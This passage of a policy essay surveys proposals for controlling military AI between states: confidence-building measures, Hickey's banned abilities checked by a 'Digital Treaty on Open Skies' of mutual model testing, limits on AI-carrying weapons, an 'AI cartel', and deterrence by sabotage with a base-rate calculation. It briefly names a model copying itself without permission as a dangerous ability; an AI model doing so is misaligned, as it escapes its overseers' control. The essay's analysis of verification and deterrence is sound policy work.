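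Fujimoto and Benz classify such steps as confidence-building measures, which aim to increase openness and cooperation without setting limits. They suggest it may be too early for formal arms control on AI, since governments are still deciding what they want from the technology and the technology could change during the talks. But waiting has a drawback if military AI becomes harder to give up in the meantime.

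### Hickey's red lines and limits on weapons

Hickey proposes that states agree on a few abilities that no model should have, such as copying itself without permission. To check whether models have these abilities, he suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Under the digital version, states would examine one another's models using fixed tests and open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Hickey expects allies to try this first.

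Testing can reveal a forbidden ability before anyone uses it, which is an advantage over a rule about conduct in war. But inspectors need to know they are testing the real model, and the owner needs to be willing to share the result. Hickey gives the example of a model that can detect the movements of mobile nuclear launchers. Its owner would probably keep that ability secret, although it is what a nuclear rival would most want to know about.

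Hickey has more confidence in limits on the weapons that carry AI. States could restrict the number or type of missiles and drones they combine with foundation models, or update existing arms treaties to account for AI. He admits that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model was inside a weapon, because its owner could change the software after they left. The limits would therefore work best if they applied to weapons regardless of their software. Inspectors can count launchers, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty, without learning much about a country's data centres.

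These limits rely on hardware, the one part of AI whose civilian and military versions Hickey scored as easy to tell apart. They would not cover Maven, because it improves the use of ordinary missiles and aircraft. They would also not cover many small drones, because the civilian and military versions are the same machine.

### An "AI cartel"

States and companies could also try to make civilian and military AI easier to tell apart. Under the proposal for an "AI cartel", the leading producers would agree to keep the two as separate products. Vaynman and Volpe argued that companies could then charge armies more and keep their foreign civilian customers. If the agreement worked, a rival could treat a civilian model as civilian and concentrate on the military ones.

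Civilian and military rockets became easier to tell apart because launching satellites and delivering warheads had different requirements. Some military AI may be diverging from civilian AI for the same reason. A drone has to react at once and can carry only a small computer, so it uses different models from the large ones behind office assistants, as Hickey notes. Military planning and weapons research don't have these constraints, so a general model may suit them as well as it suits a business.

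For those uses, a cartel would have to create a difference between civilian and military models that engineering does not require. It could remove militarily useful skills from civilian models, but civilian customers want many of the same skills. It could instead sell armies only a special version, but each member would be tempted to sell them its best general model, and the other members would have trouble detecting this because they have no access to classified networks. Any army could also download an open-weight model from a company outside the cartel.

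Governments would also have to want civilian and military AI kept separate. The Pentagon's reaction when Anthropic refused two military uses suggests that the American government currently does not want this. Hickey also considers steering general models away from military tasks, but he finds limits on weapons more practical as long as developers keep making models more general.

### Deterrence by sabotage

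Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to protect themselves without an agreement. They argue that if one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage the project, with anything from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to an air strike on a data centre. Knowing this, no country would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

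This can keep the peace only if states recognise dangerous projects in time and leave ordinary ones alone. Sorting civilian projects from military ones would not be enough, because a company's purely civilian project could count as dangerous if it led to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also want every country to strengthen its economy and armed forces with AI. Governments therefore have to distinguish this permitted competition from a bid for dominance, even though both use the same chips and data centres.

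Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are bids for dominance and that a state attacks whenever it sees a warning sign. If the sign appears in 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the ordinary ones, the chance that a project showing it is dangerous is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

Two out of three attacks would hit an ordinary project. If the sign appeared in 55% of dangerous projects and 45% of ordinary ones, only 6% of attacks would hit a dangerous project. A state that understood this might not attack, in which case the threat would deter nobody.

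Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states announce how they would respond to each step, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. Openness would help rivals tell an ordinary project from a dangerous one, but it would also help an attacker choose where to strike, so a country that feared sabotage might refuse it.

Spies would have to find out the rest, and a company's public products would reveal little. In November 2026, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model. A rival would have learned of that gap only because Kaplan published it. In a standoff based on sabotage, a company would have good reason to keep such a model secret and move it to a better-protected site. Its rivals could easily think it was preparing to seek dominance.
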